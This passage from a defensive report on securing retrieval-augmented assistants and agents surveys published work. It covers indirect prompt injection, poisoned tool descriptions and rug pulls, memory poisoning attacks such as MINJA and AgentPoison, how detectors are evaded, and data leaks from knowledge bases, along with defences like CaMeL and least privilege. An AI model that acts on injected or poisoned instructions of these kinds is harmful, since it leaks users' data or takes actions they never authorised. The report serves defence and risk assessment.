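A low rate can still produce a high risk if the system meets many injections. If each exposure has probability p of success, and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

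P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% rate and 100 exposures, this gives

P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So a system that resists 99% of injections would more likely than not fail at least once in 100.

Real exposures are not independent, as Anthropic's own figures show. The original Shade attacker succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt at every scenario had that same independent chance of success, a given scenario would have less than a four in a billion chance of surviving 200 attempts, but nine of the 40 scenarios did. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at a hard one achieve little.

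Variation of this kind lowers the chance of at least one success for a randomly chosen target. Suppose half of a company's assistants face a 2% risk per exposure and half face none. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a random assistant fails at least once in 100 exposures is

½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43

But it is 87% for an assistant in the vulnerable half. An operator who knows only the average can't tell which half an assistant is in.

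Failures can also happen together. If a company runs the same model behind 1,000 mailboxes and an attacker sends each one an email, a 1% success rate implies ten compromised mailboxes on average. The number would usually be close to ten if the emails differ and their outcomes are independent, but it could be close to zero or close to 1,000 if the emails are identical. The competition gives some reason to worry about many mailboxes failing together, because one attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust model, Opus 4.5, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

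The rate doesn't stay fixed either, because an attacker who sees an attempt fail can rewrite the text, and an operator who sees an attack can block its source. The 63% figure shows why 1% is not negligible, but it shouldn't be used as a prediction in a risk assessment.

### Ranking instructions and marking text

Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a document or tool result. They include documents with conflicting instructions in the training examples and reward the model for sticking to the original task. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe explain more about its vulnerability to attack than its raw ability does. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

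Training a model specifically to resist injections doesn't guarantee that it will, though. SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had this training, but in the competition it belonged to the group of openly available models that were generally less robust. The competition did not include the same model without the training, so the training may still have helped.

A ranking also works best when two instructions clearly conflict. Most of the competition's scenarios used instructions for actions close to the agent's existing task, such as changing an email's status while sorting emails. The model may treat such an instruction as part of that task.

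A related approach is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Simple versions put a label or a line of symbols around each retrieved passage and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside, but an attacker can imitate the label. Software can remove the reserved markers from incoming text, but it can't easily remove every phrase that resembles one. Dziemian and colleagues found GPT and Claude models relatively susceptible to fake formatting.

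*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains the model to treat text in a block labelled as data only as material to read, even when that text contains instructions. The paper tests this with instructions planted in ordinary language tasks and in the results of an agent's tools. The language-task test uses five fixed types of attack, so a good score on it would show that the model had learned the rule for familiar cases, but not how well the rule holds up against someone trying to break it.

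Operators who can't retrain a model can strengthen its written instructions. This was the most effective single measure in *INFUSE*, but its effect on agents' performance on ordinary tasks varied by model. Operators should test both its effectiveness and its effect on ordinary tasks before adopting it.

### Detectors

A detector inspects text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, but against Sonnet 5 only from 19.5% to 15.8%. Even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A detector that stops four attacks in five is much less valuable against someone who can keep sending documents than against someone who gets one try.

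False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. As an invented example, suppose one passage in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of clean passages. In a million passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Real injections are presumably rare in most company files too. If the software blocks every flagged passage, staff will lose access to useful documents. If a person reviews each alarm, the reviewer may soon stop looking carefully.

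Some detectors read the model's internal activations instead of the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that a probe could tell instructions from data even when the content and format changed. But recognising an instruction is different from knowing whether the model is about to follow it, and a detector that only recognises instructions would also flag legitimate ones, including much of a staff handbook. The team also altered the model's internal state, using differences between runs where an attack worked and runs where it failed. This reduced attack success, but alterations that worked for one channel transferred poorly to others.

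There is still little evidence on which internal signals are best. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared several methods, but only on two fairly small models, and describes its results as an early indicator.

Attackers can target a detector that uses a language model, because it has to read the suspicious text and so has the same weakness as the model it protects. In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, a company that protects and hosts websites, found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions aimed at its AI detection system (*Adversarial deception*, 2026).

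### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adjusts to it. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have done poorly in these evaluations. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences in 2025 and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). Dziemian and colleagues also cite adaptive attacks that easily defeated defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%.

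Models and defences have improved since those tests, and a defence that fails against a determined expert can still stop the crude attacks that an operator is more likely to meet. But a success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks is closer to a minimum than to a maximum. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants had more information than real attackers would. That holds for attackers of the same skill, but skill can rise quickly, as the stronger version of Shade shows.

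OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues argue for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions, so that security depends less on the model's judgement.

### Safe documents can also weaken refusals

Retrieved text can change a model's behaviour without containing any instruction. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieval. The retriever supplied five paragraphs per question from English Wikipedia. The harmful requests came from the user, and no attacker had tampered with the knowledge base. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

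Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain only a little of this, because just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained unsafe material. With safe sets, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and with unsafe sets 31.5%. Weighting each rate by how often such sets occurred gives

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

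The retrieved documents were therefore safe for about four-fifths of the unsafe answers. In some cases the model repurposed harmless information, for example by turning an article about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added its own knowledge, although it was told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect this happens because a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests that models are trained to refuse, but they did not test this.

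All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer work finds a less uniform effect. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five openly available models on 346 harmful questions. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so differences in retrieval could not affect the result. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the same topic without the answer, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unsafe answers clearly more often than without retrieval, and Phi-4-14B did so slightly more often. The other three models gave them about as often as without retrieval, or less often. Random harmless documents made every model safer than it was with no documents, so a longer context alone is not enough to cause the problem.

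The newer study tested five small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms. Qwen was the third safest of the five without retrieval, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer or covered its topic. An operator who chooses a model by its refusal rate in ordinary chat could therefore choose badly, and should also measure that rate with the company's own documents in the context.

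## What do tools and memory add to the risk?

If the leave assistant can only write answers, a hidden instruction in a supplier's page can make it misinform an employee, who may still notice that something is wrong. If the assistant can also send email, such an instruction can make it send a message before anyone has read the message. The model still produces only text, but other software carries out the tool calls in that text.

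Harm through a tool therefore needs one more step than harm through an answer. For a single planted text,

P(harmful action) = P(text reaches the context) × P(model issues the call, having read it) × P(software carries out the call)

The first two factors depend on the retriever and the model, and nobody can yet guarantee that either is zero. The operator decides the third. For example, an assistant without an email tool can't send email, whatever the model writes.

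### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. Tran and colleagues apply the term to company RAG systems, where a user or component without permission can trick a more privileged one into acting on its behalf. For example, someone outside the company can't open its files or send email from its address, but the company's assistant can. The outsider can send an employee a calendar invitation with an instruction in its notes. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant reads the files and sends the email with its own valid credentials, and the log shows an authorised account acting within its permissions.

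The usual remedy is to run each request with the permissions of the employee who made it. That stops one employee from using the assistant to open another's files. It protects much less against the invitation, because the employee who asked for a summary of the week probably has permission to read files and send email. A check on the user's identity can't detect that someone else's text prompted the tool call.

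### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a simple test for whether an attacker could steal data through an agent. The test is whether the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate outward. Besides email, stolen data can leave in the address of a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks.

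The table applies the test to four tool sets. The first three come from the experiments in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), and the fourth is a simple research assistant.

| Tool set | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a mailbox and sends messages | Yes | Yes, because anyone can send an email | Yes | Yes |
| Reads confidential files and exports documents | Yes | Only if outsiders supply some of the files | Only if exports can leave the company | Depends on both settings |
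| Looks up cryptocurrency prices and makes transactions | Little, apart from the account itself | Yes, if outside text comes with the prices | Yes | Usually not |
| Searches the public web and answers on screen | No | Yes | Yes, through search queries and page requests | No |

Connecting the web assistant to the company's files would complete the trifecta. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources in this way. Each tool may look harmless by itself, so an operator has to check the whole set whenever anyone adds one.

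Willison says that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three. That was fair in June 2025, but it is too strong for the best current models, which resist most known attacks. The test is still useful because it doesn't depend on how well a model resists attacks. But it covers only data theft, and the cryptocurrency agent could lose its owner's money without leaking any data.

### Tool descriptions and selection

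A model learns what a tool does from a short document that gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and its inputs. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), models most commonly use this information to choose a tool. Whoever writes the document can therefore influence that choice.

Systems with many tools often choose in two steps, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write as

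d* = E(q, Topₖ(q; D))

Here q is the task, D is the library of tool documents, E is the model and d* is the tool it selects. A retriever first finds the k documents most similar to the task, using the same search that a RAG system runs over passages, and the model then picks one. A malicious tool document therefore has to meet much the same two conditions as a planted passage. It must rank in the top k, and the model must choose it over the alternatives.

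ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, adds one malicious document to the library. The attacker knows what kind of task to target but can't see the library, the retriever, the model or users' exact requests. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 96% of attempts on MetaTool, a public dataset of tool choices. Defences did poorly. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, and one filter for improbable text missed 86% of the malicious documents.

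GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models might choose better. The attack also requires the operator's library to accept a tool the attacker published on an open platform. A company that uses ten tools and approves each one by hand is much less exposed than one whose agent searches a public catalogue.

A malicious tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it, because its description is in the context while the model decides how to use other tools. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes an attack, MCP-ITP, that steers a legitimate high-privilege tool this way. The MCPTox benchmark contains 84 poisoned tools across 23 real servers. According to *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), each is meant to change one input to a particular tool call, such as a file path or a recipient. An operator who checked only which tools an agent had called would see nothing unusual, so the log needs to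 include the inputs too.

### Tool results

Tool results are a more common way in, since an attacker doesn't have to publish a tool. An email, a web page or the subject line of a bank transfer is enough. Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established how researchers measure these attacks. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, and it pairs every task with every goal in the same setting:

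40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 560 + 144 + 105 + 140 = 949 pairs

*SecOPD* (2026) explains that AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, so an agent can succeed at both. A user who gets the result they asked for may not know that the agent also did what the attacker wanted.

Scores on these tests have improved a lot. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) ran all 949 pairs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, though the paper warns that the zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark.

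*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason for that caution. Most of AgentDojo's attack goals, such as changing a password while the user is arranging a payment, have little to do with the user's task. Gong and colleagues wrote new goals that stay close to the task. If the user wants a recurring payment of 50, for example, the attacker might aim for the wrong date or a payment of 51. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo.

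| Model | Original goals | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful version of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An attack on the new goals counted once the agent made the specified tool call, while an attack on the original goals had to change the simulated environment. But the difference between 2.3% and 32.4% is too large to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate than GLM-5.3 on the original goals but a higher one on the incorrect versions, so a ranking based on the original goals can mislead a buyer.

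These attacks were also chosen in advance. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During training, its success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 6.1% to 45.0%. The same attacker reached only 7.3% against the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, but the researchers had no budget to train it against that model.

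An attack can also do damage when the model resists it. In *INFUSE*, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most resistant models, with an attack success rate of 8.4%, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. The attack success rate doesn't include this loss of availability for the operator.

### Third-party tool servers

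Many companies connect their agents to tool servers that somebody else runs. The operator sees the inputs the agent sends, writes the tool descriptions and controls the results.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) distinguishes static tool poisoning, where the first list of tools already contains malicious content, from a "rug pull", where the server changes its definitions after the agent has connected. Reviewing a tool before approving it helps only against static poisoning. The study's scanner checked for changes by requesting the list of tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call, so it would miss a change made the next day.

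A better precaution is to save the approved descriptions and block the tool if they change. This doesn't catch changes to the server's code, which the owner can alter while leaving every description the same. A reviewer who reads one description at a time can also miss an attack spread across several, such as ShareLock, which *Labels Are Not Endpoints* mentions.

The software that runs the tool loop may affect the risk, along with the model and the server. To test this, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) combines 12 agent frameworks with 18 models and 45 scenarios, for 9,720 cases. Four scenarios only mention a special delivery channel in the tool's description, and the test doesn't use it. A good result on those four would show that the model ignored the claim, not that the channel was secure.

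### Model output in other software

Some programs display a model's output on a web page, or run it as a query or command, without a separate tool call. If the program does not validate the output, text from a retrieved document can reach software that would not accept it directly from an outsider. OWASP lists this risk as improper output handling.

Tools often have weaknesses that web developers faced long before language models. The scanner in *Exposed by Design*, for example, checks whether a tool server passes its inputs to the operating system as commands, and whether a tool that fetches web addresses will also fetch internal ones that outsiders can't reach. Now a model writes the input, and a developer may wrongly assume that this makes it safe.

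The established fixes work here too. A program can use parameterised queries for databases and convert special characters before it displays text on a page. It can also reject any value that doesn't have the expected form, such as that of a date or an employee number, though this won't catch a valid date that is the wrong one. These measures take little work and don't depend on recognising an attack, so operators have little reason to leave them out.

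### Runaway cost

An agent that keeps calling tools can run up a large bill without doing anything forbidden. The context usually grows with each pass, and the model reads all of it again. If the context starts with c tokens and each pass adds t, then over n passes the model reads

n × c + t × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. Suppose c is 5,000 and t is 2,000. Ten passes come to 140,000 tokens and forty come to 1,760,000, so four times as many passes cost more than twelve times as much. (Providers often charge less for text the model has already read, which reduces the difference.) Tool descriptions add to c even when the agent doesn't use the tools, and paid services may charge for every call.

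An attacker could cause this with a document that makes the agent keep searching, but a badly written tool that returns the same error each time can cause it without an attack. The simplest defence is to limit passes and spending. Gong and colleagues, for instance, stopped their agents after 15 rounds of tool calls. If all users share one limit, a single user can exhaust it and stop the service for everyone else. Separate limits for each user avoid this.

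### Why memory makes an exposure last

Without memory, an injected instruction normally loses its effect when the session ends. If the system saves the instruction, or a summary of it, the agent may act on it weeks later in a conversation unrelated to the original document. MITRE lists this in ATLAS as a form of *AI Agent Context Poisoning*.

The early attacks differ mainly in how the attacker gets a record into memory. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few records directly to the store and put the attack's trigger in the user's request. Across agents for driving, question answering and health records, the system retrieved the planted records 82% of the time and the attack achieved its final goal 63% of the time, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Few outsiders could do both, so these figures apply to an attacker with unusually good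 access.

MINJA requires much less access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers. The agent itself saves the malicious records, and a later user's similar question retrieves them. In one test, the attack aimed to make a medical agent use one patient's data to answer a question about another. On average, 98.2% of attempts to store a record succeeded and 76.8% of attacks had the intended effect. The attack needs a memory that all users share. If each user has a separate one, the attacker has to take over the victim's account first.

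In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker supplies a document instead of a query. The document caused an agent to build a store of 110 past "experiences", ten of which recommended unsafe shortcuts. Those ten records were 9% of the store, but they accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals (47.9%) when the agent was asked 12 ordinary questions. The study did not count how often the agent then did something unsafe. It also assumed that the agent runs code it finds in documents. An attacker who can get code to run on a company's machine has more direct ways to cause harm than editing the agent's memory.

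### Later tests of memory attacks

MINJA's success depends heavily on what is already in memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but only 6.67% of the time after they added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. For a small Llama model, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

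The direction of this result makes sense, because genuine records compete with the planted ones for a place in the context. The exact figures are weak evidence, because the experiment used only one pair of patients and one final question. It tested 50 variants of the attack, but 6.67% isn't a possible share of 50 attempts. The agent also found records by counting the character edits between two texts, which favoured genuine records that mentioned only the targeted patient. A system that compares embeddings might behave differently.

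How the system decides what to save also matters. *MemPoison* (2026) reran AgentPoison and MINJA with several memory designs. Both attacks still worked with some designs, but their success rates were close to zero with LangMem, which saves selected information. The paper then presents an attack designed to get past that kind of selection, so the low rates apply only to the older attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack through tool results because it needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, and simply removing duplicates would stop it.

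In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far. They added malicious text to a single tool result, then let an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna continue with ordinary tasks in new sessions. The table shows how many runs had at least one later session in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column comes from longer runs that mixed several kinds of task and started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory.

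| Memory system | Ordinary malicious text | Text adapted to the memory system | After about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

Four of the five systems saved some form of the malicious text in at least 97% of the runs with ordinary text. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, did so in 61%. The systems differed more in how often they later retrieved the text. When a system retrieved the ordinary version, the agent acted on it about a quarter of the time or less. A company could therefore change its exposure by changing its memory software while keeping the same model.

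The earlier conversations reduced how often the agent followed the attacker's instruction, from up to 21% of later tasks in the first set of runs to at most 5.3%. But with Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the agent still followed the instruction at least once in 45.2% of runs, because a stored instruction has many chances to work when an agent handles many tasks.

### Cleaning up a poisoned memory

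Deleting the first malicious record may not be enough, because when an agent acts on a stored instruction, the system may save the result as a new memory. With adapted text and A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved malicious text retrieved at least one of these later copies, and 13% retrieved only later copies. An administrator would have to trace everything the system had written since the exposure, which requires a record of which memories were in the context when it wrote each new one.

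A model that recognises a malicious memory may not remove it. In a test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a malicious rule in its memory and refused to act on it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it. The rule stayed in memory for later sessions. Asking first is reasonable for a model that might be wrong, but if the user misses the warning, the next session depends on the model recognising the rule again.

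Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record after it completes a task successfully, and ignore records without a valid signature. They did not test this, but signing should stop an attacker who writes directly to the store. It would probably not stop MINJA, because there the agent creates the malicious records itself in what looks like normal use. Recording the source of each memory would help more, since the system could then refuse to treat text from a web page as a user's preference. Giving each user a separate memory also removes MINJA's easiest route.

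### Limiting permissions and asking for approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about leave needs to read the handbook and perhaps the employee's own calendar, but not to delete files or email strangers. If a task does require one of those tools, the assistant can have it for that task alone. This lowers the third factor in the formula at the start of the section to zero for every action the tools can't perform. However, the agent also can't perform those actions when a user legitimately wants them.

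Narrower requests also seem to help. *AutoDojo* (2026) grouped user tasks by how much they left the agent to decide. In the banking setting, with no defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user left the action open. The model is older and the groups were small, but the pattern is plausible because if a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, almost any instruction in an email could be part of the job.

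When a task does require an action, the software can ask the user to approve it first. The main objection is that people approve requests by habit. Someone who has allowed thirty harmless requests in a morning is unlikely to study the next one. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks run without a person, so their scores don't measure how much approval helps.

Approval is most likely to work if the software asks rarely and shows exactly what will happen. The software could let the assistant read the handbook freely and ask the user only before the assistant sends money, deletes records or contacts someone new. In Gong and colleagues' payment example, the prompt "Schedule the payment?" would hide the change from 50 to 51. A prompt with the recipient, amount and date would at least give the user a chance to notice it. The software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a summary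 written by the model could repeat the attacker's version.

### Separating the plan from the data

In 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* set out six ways to build agents that don't rely on the model recognising an attack. Its central rule, which Willison quotes, is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Applied strictly, this prevents a lot of what people want agents to do, so the practical question is how much useful work a system can still do under the rule.

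CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, follows this approach by using two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools.
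3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against security policies. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

CaMeL protects the sequence of actions much better than the truth of the data. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email the team the dates in a supplier's notice. The program fetches the notice, has the quarantined model extract the dates, and sends them to the team. A hidden instruction in the notice can't add another recipient, because the program was complete before either model read the notice. But the notice can still contain false dates, and CaMeL will send them. The notice can also affect which steps run if the program includes a choice that depends on its contents.

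Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. On their version of AgentDojo, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all of the original 12.9%. The test couldn't show a benefit for GPT-5.5 because none of the attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. The argument for using CaMeL with a strong model is that it should also protect against attacks nobody has tried yet, which a benchmark of known attacks can't measure.

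The remaining successful attacks all worked because one agent put untrusted text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. An extended design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded against it. The tests used no security policies, so they measured only the effect of this separation.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the program has to be complete before the agent sees any data. CaMeL therefore can't add a step, as an ordinary agent can, when a search result shows that the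 task needs one. The same problem would arise if an employee asked the assistant to follow the steps in a setup guide.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, so any loss in performance probably depends a lot on the tasks. A company with predictable tasks may lose little, but one that uses agents for open-ended research could lose much more and should measure the effect on its own tasks first.

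Filters are easier to add than CaMeL, but they don't necessarily reduce task completion any less. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard cut the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4% when there was no attack. It stopped every fixed attack, but attacks adapted to it still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The models and tasks differ from those in the CaMeL tests, so the losses aren't directly comparable.

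### Limiting what can leave

The last approach is to limit the system's ability to send data out, which is one part of the trifecta. The operator can allow requests only to approved addresses, stop the chat window from loading images from unknown servers, and restrict email to known recipients. Willison notes that companies usually fix reported data theft in their products by closing the channel through which the data left. These limits also work against a backdoored tool-use model.

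Such limits are easier to check than a model's judgement because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting text. They block some legitimate work, such as a first email to a new supplier, and the studies above don't measure how much. Data can also leak through an approved service if outsiders can read what the agent posts there, as in a public code repository. The list may therefore need to specify which parts of a service the agent can write to, as well as which services it can reach.

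Limits on outgoing traffic protect confidentiality but do little for integrity. A payment of 51 instead of 50 to an approved recipient would pass every check on the destination, and so would an instruction to delete a file inside the company. For those cases the operator still needs narrow permissions, checks on the values in each call, and backups to undo wrong actions.

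## What can leak from the knowledge base?

Blocking an assistant's outgoing requests doesn't stop information from leaking through its answers. A user can ask the leave assistant about salaries without triggering a tool call, and someone who copies its index can bypass the assistant entirely. There are four kinds of leak, which differ in what the attacker can see and what information is disclosed.

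| Leak | What the attacker can see | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | Answers, through an ordinary account | Passages the user has no right to read |
| Extraction through queries | Answers to a series of questions | Stored text, or the facts in it |
| Membership inference | Answers, plus a document the attacker already has or can describe | Whether that document is in the knowledge base |
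| Embedding inversion | Stored embeddings, for example from a copied index | Some or all of the wording of the passages |

A defence against one of these may do nothing about another. A permission check can keep an employee out of the salary folder, but it can't stop a subscriber with access to every article in a licensed database from copying them all. A model trained to leak its sources, or an agent tricked into emailing them, can disclose the same text by other routes. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) also count users' questions as a source of leaks, because these can contain private details and remain in logs.

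### Passages the user has no right to read

Retrieval doesn't depend on who is asking, so a restricted passage can reach anyone whose question is similar to it unless other software checks permissions. The user needs no skill and may not be looking for the passage.

The danger is greatest when several customers, known as tenants, share an index. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) found that retrieval without a permission check leaked another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes. This shows that similarity search alone hardly separates tenants, though not how many companies leave out the check.

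The order in which the software searches and checks permissions affects which passages it can use. Suppose a payroll company runs one leave assistant for several employers, and the retriever returns the three highest-scoring passages. For one employee's question, the top five passages score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the first three belong to another employer. If the software searches first and checks permissions afterwards, it fetches those three, discards them all and has nothing to answer from. If it searches only the permitted passages, it finds the ones that score 0.85 and 0.80.

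Checking permissions before searching is also safer. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, cites a test in which searching first still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Users did not necessarily read that text, but it had left the database, so a later mistake could reveal it. In another test the survey cites, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. A drop from two leaks to none is weak evidence by itself. The better argument for this design is that a passage the search never returns can't reach the generator.

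Permission checks depend on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when 12.5% of the labels are missing. When the software allowed access to unlabelled documents, models copied passages of at least 20 tokens from 9.4–12.5% of the documents that should have been off limits. Blocking unlabelled documents prevented this but slightly lowered F1 on ordinary questions, from 0.250–0.369 across four models to 0.226–0.349. Blocking unlabelled documents doesn't help when a document has the wrong label.

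Software that predicts permissions is less dependable than software that looks them up. Liu and colleagues report that an AI filter based on users' roles scored 0.89 on a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

An agent with broad access may also have to decide for itself whether to open a record. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), GPT 6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, passed 86.1% of access-gated tasks without a checklist and all of them with one. The checklist is easy to add and clearly worth including. But the suite had only 12 such tasks, so the perfect score doesn't justify removing the check in the database.

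Graph stores need more than one permission check because the retriever finds a matching item and then follows links to others. An employee who is allowed to see a project page could therefore reach the salary record of someone who works on it. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at every link. Liu and colleagues note that defences for systems combining graphs with ordinary search remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

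### Extracting stored text through queries

A user with a legitimate account can try to copy the knowledge base by asking a series of questions. The attack works only if the retriever returns useful passages and the generator repeats what they contain, because the attacker sees only the answers.

*The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports early tests on about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 doctor-patient conversations from the HealthCareMagic collection. Each test used 250 prompts, and the retriever returned two documents per prompt. The table shows how many prompts made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens directly from a stored document.

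| Knowledge base | Attacker wants any text | Attacker wants particular information |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 115 of 250 | 183 of 250 |
| Company emails | 116 of 250 | 129 of 250 |

The 115 successful medical prompts produced 106 distinct excerpts from a store of 200,000 conversations. The test showed that text leaked easily, but not that an attacker could soon copy the whole store. It also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The finding about summarising retrieved documents as a defence is still useful. It roughly halved the leakage when the attacker wanted any text, but did much less against an attacker who wanted particular details. A good summary keeps the details that seem relevant to the question, which may be the ones the attacker wants.

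Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval can reduce a different leak, in which a model outputs private data memorised during training. They tested GPT-Neo, a small model whose training text included the Enron emails. In 5,000 prompts without retrieval, it output 245 email addresses from its training data. With medical conversations in the knowledge base, it output two. In a separate test of 1,000 prompts, it reproduced 213 training passages without retrieval and between 33 and 70 with retrieval.

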